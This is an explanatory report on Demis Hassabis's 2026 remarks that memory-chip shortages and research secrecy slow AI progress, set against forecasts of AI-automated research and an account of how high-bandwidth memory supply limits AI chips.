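# Demis Hassabis on memory shortages, closed research and the pace of AI progress

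## What Hassabis said in January 2026 and the case behind it

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind, later renamed Google DeepMind, in 2010 and ran it until August 2026. In January 2026 he told the news site Semafor that shortages of components, at that time memory chips, were limiting how fast AI could advance, and that companies under commercial pressure now shared less of their research. He also said a slower pace might be a good thing. His laboratory, which made the Gemini models, was then one of the few at the front of the field, and he expected AI to match the full range of human abilities within about a decade.

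Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, spoke to Hassabis shortly before the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Albergotti's article, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (2026), appeared on 21 January.

McDowell (2026), introducing a talk at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes Hassabis as a chess prodigy who developed video games and then became a neuroscientist. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). Two years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The company's next large project, AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

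### Chips, memory and AGI

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Training produces a model by adjusting these parameters using data. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for users. Both use compute, the computing capacity available for training, testing and running models.

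Compute comes from AI chips, which are processors such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. They need memory to hold the parameters and intermediate results while they calculate. Phones and ordinary computers use a kind of memory called DRAM. AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM dies placed beside the processor so that data reaches it very fast.

Open research means publishing methods and results so that anyone, including competitors, can use them. Much of the current AI industry grew out of it. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design that today's language models use, and DeepMind put AlphaFold's predictions for about 200 million proteins into a free public database.

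AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, and Hassabis uses a strict one. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked him about it in Davos in the same week as the Semafor article. Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, stressing the word "all". Solving a hard mathematical conjecture would not be enough, because the best mathematicians also come up with the conjectures. He wanted to see a system devise a theory like Einstein's general relativity, or start a new genre of art as Picasso did, and he added the physical skill that athletes and robots need. Others use less demanding definitions, so Hassabis and the head of another laboratory may be predicting different events when they give a date for AGI.

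### Hassabis's words and the reporter's

Later retellings of the Semafor interview tend to mix Hassabis's words with Albergotti's. Hassabis is quoted on components as saying, "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow." The phrase "high-bandwidth memory" is Albergotti's. The difference matters little, since the same few companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM. Hassabis expected the shortage to move to something else, so a recovery in memory supply would not by itself prove him wrong. That expectation also makes his claim harder to test, because some input will always be the scarcest in any industry that grows this quickly.

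He then said that AI had entered an era of "full commercialization", in which laboratories are under strain because they have to balance serving models to users with training new ones.

Hassabis said that commercial pressure meant companies could not share some research as openly as before, which he called "a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". Albergotti's summary went further, stating that private research was slowing the exchange of ideas that had once lifted the field out of obscurity. Hassabis did not say in the quoted remark that secrecy slows progress. People at leading laboratories had told Albergotti the opposite of his summary, that staff move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. Albergotti took Hassabis to disagree with them and noted that Hassabis had not quantified the effect. Hassabis did recall a time when only a few dozen people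 worked seriously on AI and most of them were good friends, which is consistent with Albergotti's reading but does not confirm it.

Hassabis's most noticed remark about the pace of AI progress was that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". He thought progress was slower than it could have been but did not much mind, because there was a great deal to think through, from commercial questions to philosophical ones, and not much time left before AGI. Albergotti went further, suggesting that the limits might act as "natural guardrails" for the technology. The "paradox" in the headline is also Albergotti's idea. It is that the commercial success of generative AI may delay whatever is supposed to come after it, since the money and chips now go to running existing models for more and more users. Hassabis said neither of these things in the quoted passages.

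### Why a shortage of chips would slow research

Hassabis's comments across several interviews together make a case that a chip shortage affects research as well as how many people can use AI. The case starts from what he thought AI still lacked.

In Davos he told Kantrowitz that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He allowed that scaling up existing techniques could turn out to be enough, but if pushed he would bet against it. In April he put the chance that something was missing at about even. His list of candidates stayed much the same:

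- Continual learning. A model stops learning when its training ends. It can look up a fact on the web, but its parameters do not change, and the next day it has to look up the fact again. Hassabis compared this with the brain, which seems to replay the day's memories during sleep and work some of them into what it already knows.
- Better memory, in a sense that has nothing to do with memory chips. Models keep everything relevant to a task in a context window, the stretch of text that they can take into account at once. Hassabis called this "brute force" and wanted systems that store only what is important.
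- Planning over long periods. People spend four years on a degree in order to have a better job in ten, and he thought that models could not yet plan in this way.
- Consistency. Models did remarkable things when a user put a question in one form and failed at elementary ones when the wording shifted a little.

Each of these calls for a new idea, and testing new ideas takes chips. Hassabis explained this link most clearly on a business podcast, in 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026; transcript on the website Versolexis). When the host, Harry Stebbings, asked about the biggest bottlenecks, Hassabis named compute, partly because larger models trained with more compute perform better and partly because researchers need compute for experiments. "The cloud is our workbench," he said. A researcher has to try a new algorithm at a reasonable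 scale, because an idea that works in a small model often fails in the main system. A laboratory with many researchers and many ideas therefore needs a lot of compute even before it starts training a model for release.

DeepMind's early history illustrates this. According to McDowell, Hassabis recalled at Stanford the company's first attempt to have a program learn the 1970s video game Pong from only the pixels on the screen. For what felt like six months, though it may have been two, the program did not win a single point, and Hassabis wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then it won a point, and soon whole games. They could only find out whether it would work by running it. The whole company ran on a couple of million dollars at the time. Testing an idea at the scale of a modern language model takes far more hardware, so the number of ideas a laboratory can try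 depends on how many chips it can spare.

Serving users requires the same chips. In January 2025, a year before the Davos interview, Hassabis complained of this in Semafor's *Google DeepMind CEO on the AI tricks up the company’s sleeve*. He said a laboratory that builds a very good model can become a victim of its own success, because everyone wants the model and the company must use more of its fixed number of chips to serve it. The article also pointed out that models give better answers when they spend longer working on a question, so each answer can take more compute than before, and demand rises even if the number of users stays flat. Google's user base also grew, and by August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users.

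A hypothetical example shows why this squeeze could hurt research more than the headline shortage suggests. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for serving users and 40 for research. Over a year it wants 50 more units but can buy only 10, while its users' needs grow from 60 to 80. If it serves them all, research drops from 40 units to 30, a loss of a quarter, even though the laboratory's total compute has grown. The company doesn't have to serve every user first. It can raise prices, impose limits or offer a smaller model, although the income from serving pays for the next order of chips. Hassabis used the word "balance", and management decides how to strike it.

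In February 2026 he returned to the subject in an interview with CNBC. India Today's *Google DeepMind chief says AI development could soon reach a choke point* (2026) reported his warning that memory was becoming a "choke point" and his remark that laboratories need chips to test their ideas. India Today also wrote that growth could come to a standstill, which is a stronger claim than his other statements at the time. In April he said that in most areas AI was ahead of where he had expected, and that scaling up still brought substantial returns, though somewhat smaller than at the start.

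The argument holds up better than the obvious reply suggests, and it does not depend on whether Hassabis is right about the missing breakthroughs. Laboratories need chips to find out which new ideas work if AGI requires them, and to scale up existing ideas if it does not, so a shortage delays them either way. His complaint about secrecy supports the same argument, although he did not connect the two himself. Other laboratories can skip the experiments behind a published result, but if the result stays private, several may use scarce compute to find the same thing or rule out the same dead end.

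Hassabis has not said how large any of these effects is. He gave no figure for the ideas that wait for a trial at Google DeepMind, or for the time that twice as many chips would save. Some of his other remarks suggest a limit to how much secrecy can slow the field. In the Versolexis transcript he says that developers of open models usually need about six months to work out and rebuild what the leading laboratories have done. A secret that lasts six months can delay the rest of the field on that idea by at most about six months.

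He also has a stake in the argument. In the same conversation he credited Google's research groups with about 90 percent of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry, and predicted that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would pull further ahead as existing ideas were exhausted. Google would benefit if progress depended on original research and plenty of compute, because it has a large research staff and designs its own chips. This does not make the argument wrong, but if the 90 percent figure is even roughly right, Google's decision to publish less probably hurt the field more than any other laboratory's did.

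### An estimate that moved closer

Despite all this, Hassabis expected AGI fairly soon. In January he told Kantrowitz that it was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. In February, at an AI summit in India, he said five to eight years, according to Outlook Business' *AI is a Huge Opportunity for India's Youth*. By April he saw "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. In May, after Google's developer conference, he gave 2030 as his broad expectation and 2029 as a possibility, as Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported. At Stanford the same week, he said about 2030, give or take a year.

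Hassabis does not describe this as a change of mind. He told Stebbings that he and his co-founder Shane Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take around twenty years, and that the field was pretty much on track. That is hard to reconcile with the range he gave in January, which only begins in 2031. The demanding definition he had just given Kantrowitz, which included robots, may have pushed the date out, or he may have been speaking loosely. But the later dates did drop out of his answers between January and May, while he was calling compute the main bottleneck.

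Hassabis told Axios that he was growing more confident because AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, had started to be really useful, and coding agents were making engineers much more productive. He called this "soft self-improvement" to distinguish it from systems that improve without human help, which he said did not yet exist. By the spring, he was describing both a shortage that holds researchers back and tools that speed them up. He did not say which had the stronger effect, though there is a hint in the dates he gave.

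### The slower path he would have chosen

Hassabis again spoke in favor of a slower pace in Davos, in a session with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, which the World Economic Forum released as a podcast. At Stanford he said that if he had had a magic wand, researchers would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the best minds would have criticized each other's ideas and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. He said AGI would then have come later, perhaps by ten years, but society would still have benefited in the meantime because researchers could have developed specialized systems like AlphaFold along the way and used them against disease.

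Instead, by Hassabis's account, the chatbot arrived. Language turned out to be far easier to learn from internet text than he had expected, which made AI a product that companies could improve with engineering and money, and they began to race. Hassabis compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all of them end up worse off. A laboratory that takes extra time to make a model safer falls behind one that doesn't. He said AI was progressing faster than people's understanding of it.

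A shortage of memory chips would fulfil only part of this wish. It might allow more time, but it wouldn't get rivals to check each other's work, and the secrecy that Hassabis regretted in January makes such checking harder.

### The change of role in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and became chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Google published his message to staff, along with one from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand", though he gave no year this time, and that he wanted to be free of daily operations so that he could help to influence what came next.

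Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the announcement alongside Google's troubles that summer. The next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was well behind its planned June launch. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Those two moves illustrate what people at the laboratories had told Albergotti, that ideas move with staff whether or not a company publishes them.

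Neither message mentioned a chip shortage. Pichai listed "world-class compute" among Google's strengths and told staff that the company had to accelerate. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory. He oversees research, the development of the Gemini models and the Gemini app, so he now largely decides the balance between serving and training that Hassabis had discussed in January.

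## The opposing view that AI research will speed up despite the limits

Dario Amodei, who shared the stage with Hassabis in Davos, expected AI to progress much faster. A year earlier, in Paris, he had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would do everything a person can do, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, asked whether he stood by that, he said he didn't think it would turn out to be far off. His reason was automated AI research, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. If he is right, a laboratory can get much more out of the chips it already has, and the shortages that Hassabis described matter less.

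### Amodei's loop and the steps AI cannot speed up

In the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei describes a loop in which a company makes models that are good at coding and AI research, then uses them to produce the next generation sooner. Those models are better at the same work, so the generation after that arrives sooner still. Some of Anthropic's engineers had told him that they no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most, maybe all, of a software engineer's job from start to finish. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported a blunter version, in which AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year.

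Amodei did not go through the loop in detail on stage. With the help of the account of research work in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), it looks roughly like this:

1. Researchers think of a change that might improve the model.
2. They write the code for it, and tests that will show whether it works.
3. They run experiments on AI chips.
4. They study the results, fix bugs and drop the ideas that failed.
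5. They put the ideas that worked into the training run for the next main model.
6. They use the finished model to help with the next round.

Coding agents speed up programming directly and help with bugs and results. But Amodei conceded that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, naming chips, chip manufacturing and model training time. Chips limit how many experiments a laboratory can run at once and how large its next training run can be. In its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the research group Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, found that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, more than serving models or final training runs.

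The concession matters because the training run limits the gain from faster research and coding. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to produce a new model, with four months for research and coding and two for the training run. If AI makes research and coding ten times faster, they take about twelve days, and the whole cycle takes 2.4 months. The laboratory is then only two and a half times as fast, and further improvement in coding can't bring the cycle below two months. People who expect a fast loop reply that good researchers, human or AI, also find ways to train a model with less compute, which can shorten the training run without any new chips.

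Amodei said that the loop could take a few years to close, but that it was very hard for him to see how it could take longer. He also described a second, financial loop, in which more compute makes a model more capable and a more capable model earns more. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from 100 million dollars in 2023 to 1 billion in 2024 and 10 billion in 2025. This revenue pays for more chips, as long as manufacturers can supply them.

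### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis answered that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than other fields because a system can verify the output. In the natural sciences, finding out whether a new compound works or a prediction in physics is right may require an experiment, which takes time. His idea of AGI also includes robots, so a self-improving system would sometimes have to wait for "hardware in the loop". He also repeated that AI could not yet come up with new questions and theories.

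Hassabis could "definitely see" the self-improvement loop working in coding and mathematics, and said that "we're all working on" it. He called it an unknown whether the loop could run entirely without humans. In some fields that might require AGI, which would make automated research a result of AGI rather than the way to reach it.

This answers Amodei well on curing diseases but less well on AI improving itself. AI research happens on computers and consists largely of coding and mathematics, the two areas where Hassabis expected automation to work. A system could be very bad at chemistry and still get better at improving itself. But AI research also depends on hardware, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Hassabis made that argument on the 20VC podcast rather than in Davos, where it would have helped his case more.

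Minton Beddoes finally asked what would have changed by the time the three of them met again. Amodei said the thing to watch was AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis agreed and added that if self-improvement was not enough on its own, the field would need other ideas, such as continual learning and world models, which are systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

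METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its team examined internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

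The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where Hassabis had expected the loop to work. Training compute also excludes the chips used to run experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that counting those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

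METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding goes against Hassabis's complaint more directly than anything Amodei said in January. But outsiders have trouble judging it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the METR team had found most informative, according to a notice at the top of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

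Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The company meets it when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a stock-market filing that same week, Anthropic wrote that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the METR findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra is a colleague of the METR team but did not work on the assessment.

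According to OpenAI's figures on coding agent use, its median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of 2026 but was using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. The figure for the heaviest tenth of users was above $7,000. Until June, agents in the research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday by a human.

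On 5 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed an estimate that coding-agent spending by OpenAI researchers was doubling roughly every month. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* used breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change at certain dates, so the estimate describes the recent period and not the whole year. Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long, because twelve monthly doublings would multiply it by 4,096, taking the median researcher from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day.

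The word "spending" is slightly misleading because Epoch AI valued the usage at the API prices that outside customers pay, not at OpenAI's own cost. If researchers switch to a more expensive model, the total rises even when the agents do no more work. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, noticed that the median researcher's line climbs steeply from late July. His best guess was that staff had then gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

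The figure does show that researchers find the agents worth using. Agents run on chips, and a laboratory short of chips has other uses for them, so this much internal use suggests that OpenAI values the agents' work. It doesn't show how much research they produce, because agents use up tokens, the chunks of text by which providers bill, on failed attempts as well as good ones. OpenAI itself warned that overall progress was unlikely to keep up with such measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks. It called compute another "gating factor", one that might matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

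The number of experiments per active experimenter, a measure closer to output, reached a record in August, though OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot since 2025. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did. In November the company published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers inputs, process and outputs separately. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents working without human help finished 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

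Despite these large gains in seven months, people still step in on more than half of such tasks. The deadline for Amodei's forecast about software engineers is January 2027. The rates vary by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Better serving code would let each chip handle more users and so ease the shortage Hassabis complained of, but agents were not yet very good at writing it.

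### The forecasts of November 2026

The METR findings had their greatest effect on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In April, its member Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for an automated coder (a system that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers) from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that little had changed.

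Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds that this would happen before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

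They worked out from METR's two numbers that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. (Eighty percent of a doubling, on a multiplicative scale, is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. They then used several methods to project when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

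| What they projected forward | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| The recent rate of progress in "research taste", or judgment about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Reports of how much AI speeds up researchers' work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up that comes with each point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities | July or December 2027 |
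| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods do not assume that automation will speed up progress any further. The full model does, which is one reason its date is earliest, though the date moves later when the model must also match a smaller speed-up in May. The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures. Lifland and colleagues said that they had published in a hurry and that their modeling might contain errors, but they thought it very unlikely that these would overturn the main conclusions. They may be right about the arithmetic, but the larger risk is in the input, since the METR report was their biggest single reason for changing their forecast and its low estimate is barely an acceleration.

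Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote on 13 November that he had changed his mind over the previous three months. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In his essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he estimated that AI would match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, possibly in only a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Besides the METR and OpenAI findings, he cited Anthropic's figure that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

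Patel's main argument, though, came from mathematics, and it challenges Hassabis's point about asking questions. Patel quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand something, whereas an AI laboratory can use a recipe that trains a better model without a theory of why it works.

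The AI researcher Sholto Douglas gave the example of the transformer, which dates from 2017 but which he believes someone could have invented two years earlier. Many people had already seen the promise of attention, its central technique, which lets a model pass information between distant parts of a text. Persistence and wide reading, both of which AI has in plenty, might have been enough to invent the transformer sooner.

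This is a good reply to Hassabis on creativity, but it doesn't answer his point about chips. A computer can check a mathematical proof with little computation, but a laboratory has to train a model to check an idea about training. If AI systems produce thousands of promising ideas, more experiments will have to wait for chips. Patel also still has some of his old doubts. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he repeated that today's models lack basic learning capabilities and that this makes them less productive. Hassabis had included the same gap in his list of missing breakthroughs.

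On 27 November Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil said they mainly disagreed about the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which the stock of chips stays fixed and the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI systems use these more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better systems, and the process continues through many orders of magnitude before it runs out. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak for high confidence in this scenario and gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation was 2040.

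Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and he expected current weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that. Hassabis expected that people might have to find one or two breakthroughs before AGI, whereas Kokotajlo expected research to be automated first and the automated researchers to find whatever is missing. Erdil is more cautious than either of them. His date for full automation is ten years later than the date Hassabis gave in May for AGI. Even so, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at one in five, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a plan for one.

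### Where the two views part

Amodei, like Lifland and colleagues, disagrees with Hassabis about how strongly the limits he named hold research back, but not about whether a slower pace would be welcome. Amodei told Hassabis in Davos that he preferred the longer timeline and wished it were true, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause.

Hassabis singled out memory as the component in short supply, while Amodei spoke only of chips and their manufacture. How far memory limits the number of AI chips matters a great deal if progress depends on new hardware, but much less if Kokotajlo is right, because a loop that can run on a fixed stock of chips could continue through a year in which that stock hardly grew.

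The two sides disagree most about how far chips limit research. Hassabis held that researchers need chips to find out which ideas work, while forecasters who expect AI to quickly speed up its own development believe that better AI will get far more out of the same chips. One episode at OpenAI fits Hassabis's account. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the chips assigned to that work fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had other work ready to run. Amodei also treats chips as a real constraint when he argues for withholding them from China, which he called one of the biggest things that could be done to gain time.

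People divide differently over secrecy. Some laboratory staff told Albergotti that it hardly matters, but Anthropic said its redactions to the METR assessment were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Automated research could make secrecy matter less or more. A laboratory with thousands of agents might quickly rediscover what a rival has hidden, or it might accumulate unpublished results faster than anyone else can reproduce them.

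## How a shortage of memory limits the supply of AI chips

Companies cannot finish AI chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a shortage of it can limit the supply of AI chips however many processors factories make. Micron is one of the three main makers of HBM. In December 2025, a month before Hassabis spoke to Semafor, it told investors that it expected tight supplies to last beyond 2026. By December 2026 memory cost far more than when Hassabis spoke, and AI companies had reserved so much of it that phone and computer makers expected to ship fewer devices.

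### How manufacturers build HBM

Memory makers print circuits on a thin, round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and cut it into small rectangular dies. To make HBM, they thin the dies, stack eight or twelve of them on a base die and join the layers with vertical connections that run through the silicon and carry power and data. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that HBM delivers so much data because a recent stack has more than a thousand wires running to the processor, although the signal on each wire is not especially fast. (The first author is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

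An ordinary circuit board can't hold that many wires so close together. The processor and the memory stacks therefore sit on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring. Joining these parts is called advanced packaging, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, calls its version CoWoS. The stacks have to sit right beside the processor, but designers need two of its four edges for other connections. One way to fit more memory along the other two is to make the stacks taller.

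Taller stacks fail more often, because one bad bond can ruin all the dies in the stack. If 99 percent of bonds succeed, a stack with eight bonds works 92 percent of the time (0.99^8), and a stack with twelve about 89 percent. Real losses are higher, since small misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up over twelve. The vertical connections also take up room on each die. SK Hynix, the leading maker of HBM, fitted 85 percent more data per square millimeter in its ordinary DDR4 memory than in its HBM3.

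Only a few companies make the machines that bond the layers. Until the fall of 2024, SK Hynix bought all of its HBM bonders from Hanmi. It then placed a large order with a rival, and in April 2025 Hanmi pulled its service engineers out of SK Hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues thought that without them, SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its most important products within months, if not weeks. A small new order brought the engineers back.

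### Why AI chips need so much bandwidth

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model reads 100 GB of parameters per token and the chip's memory delivers 8 TB (8,000 GB) a second, each read takes 12.5 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 80 tokens a second. A faster processor would not raise that limit, because it would only spend more of its time waiting for data.

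Serving many users at once makes better use of each read, because the processor fetches a parameter once and applies it to the next token of every conversation. With 50 users, it still reads the parameters 80 times a second but produces up to 4,000 tokens a second in total.

Each conversation also has a KV cache, a record of the text so far, which users can't share in the way they share the parameters. The chip normally keeps this cache in HBM while the conversation is active and reads it again for every new token. If each cache takes up 1 GB, the chip with 50 users has to read 150 GB for each round of tokens instead of 100. A round then takes 18.75 milliseconds, so each user gets about 53 tokens a second and the total drops to about 2,700. The caches also need space, so if the whole model takes up 100 GB of the chip's 192 GB of memory, there is room for 92 users, or far fewer if their conversations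 are long.

Both the speed and the amount of memory therefore affect how many people a chip can serve. Epoch AI uses the combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips as a rough measure of how much serving they can do, and found that the total shipped since 2022 was growing about fourfold a year. In training on text, the processor does more calculation for each piece of data it reads, so the processor itself is more often the limit. But laboratories now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how they score. Writing out these attempts uses the chips in much the same way as serving does. A shortage of HBM therefore affects both sides of the balance that Hassabis described.

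Developers use most of the memory that each new generation of chips adds. According to Patel and colleagues, they run larger models and longer conversations, and they relax the techniques they had used to save memory. Nvidia's A100 had 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, while its planned Rubin Ultra has about a terabyte.

### Why supply rises slowly

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to open, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Until new factories open, the three companies can make more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mainly by converting production lines that make ordinary DRAM. The conversion requires extra machines, chiefly for HBM's vertical connections, and reduces output. TechInsights' *The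 Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) estimated that HBM uses roughly three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, a standard kind of DRAM.

Suppose the industry makes 100 wafers of ordinary DRAM, each holding one unit of data, and moves 10 of them to HBM. At a ratio of 3.5 to one, those 10 wafers yield about 2.9 units for AI chip designers, while phone, computer and server makers lose 10 units of ordinary memory. Total output falls by about 7 percent, to 92.9 units. This is why a shortage that began with specialized memory for AI chips raised the price of memory in cheap phones.

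New factories will ease the shortage less than their number suggests. SK Hynix's managers told analysts on an earnings call in October that advanced products take more steps to make and that finer manufacturing processes no longer yield as many extra bits as they used to (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

The makers also have reasons not to expand as fast as they can. The memory business has long gone through booms and slumps, and a factory that opens in a slump loses money. On the same call, SK Hynix said it would construct the buildings for new plants early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines to match demand, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. This caution makes business sense for SK Hynix, whose operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 80 percent of its revenue. The supply available to AI companies therefore depends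 partly on how long the memory makers believe the boom will last.

### Epoch AI's estimates for 2025

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the supply of advanced processor dies. It concluded that HBM and packaging were the main limits on the production of AI chips that year.

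The study compares what the four companies used with what the industry could supply. For the first part, Epoch AI worked out how many chips of each type the companies had sold or used from their revenue and estimated prices, then added the stocks held by Nvidia and AMD. It multiplied the number of chips by what each one contains, with an allowance for defective parts. For the second part it needed a different method for each component:

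- Processor dies: TSMC's revenue from advanced processes divided by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up to include other manufacturers. This gave about 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers.
- HBM: Micron's estimates of the value of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.
- Packaging: analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity, since TSMC does not publish it. This gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

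Factories make the dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging happens about eight weeks before, so Epoch AI moved the supply figures back to match these lead times. It then ran the calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from plausible ranges, and took the median result.

Every step depends on estimates. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so the mix of chips sold is partly a guess, especially when old and new generations are on sale together. Epoch AI did not count inventory at Google and Amazon, which probably makes their use look too low. It also measured HBM in dollars but the other two components in wafers, so a company that pays above the average price for HBM appears to take more of the supply than it does.

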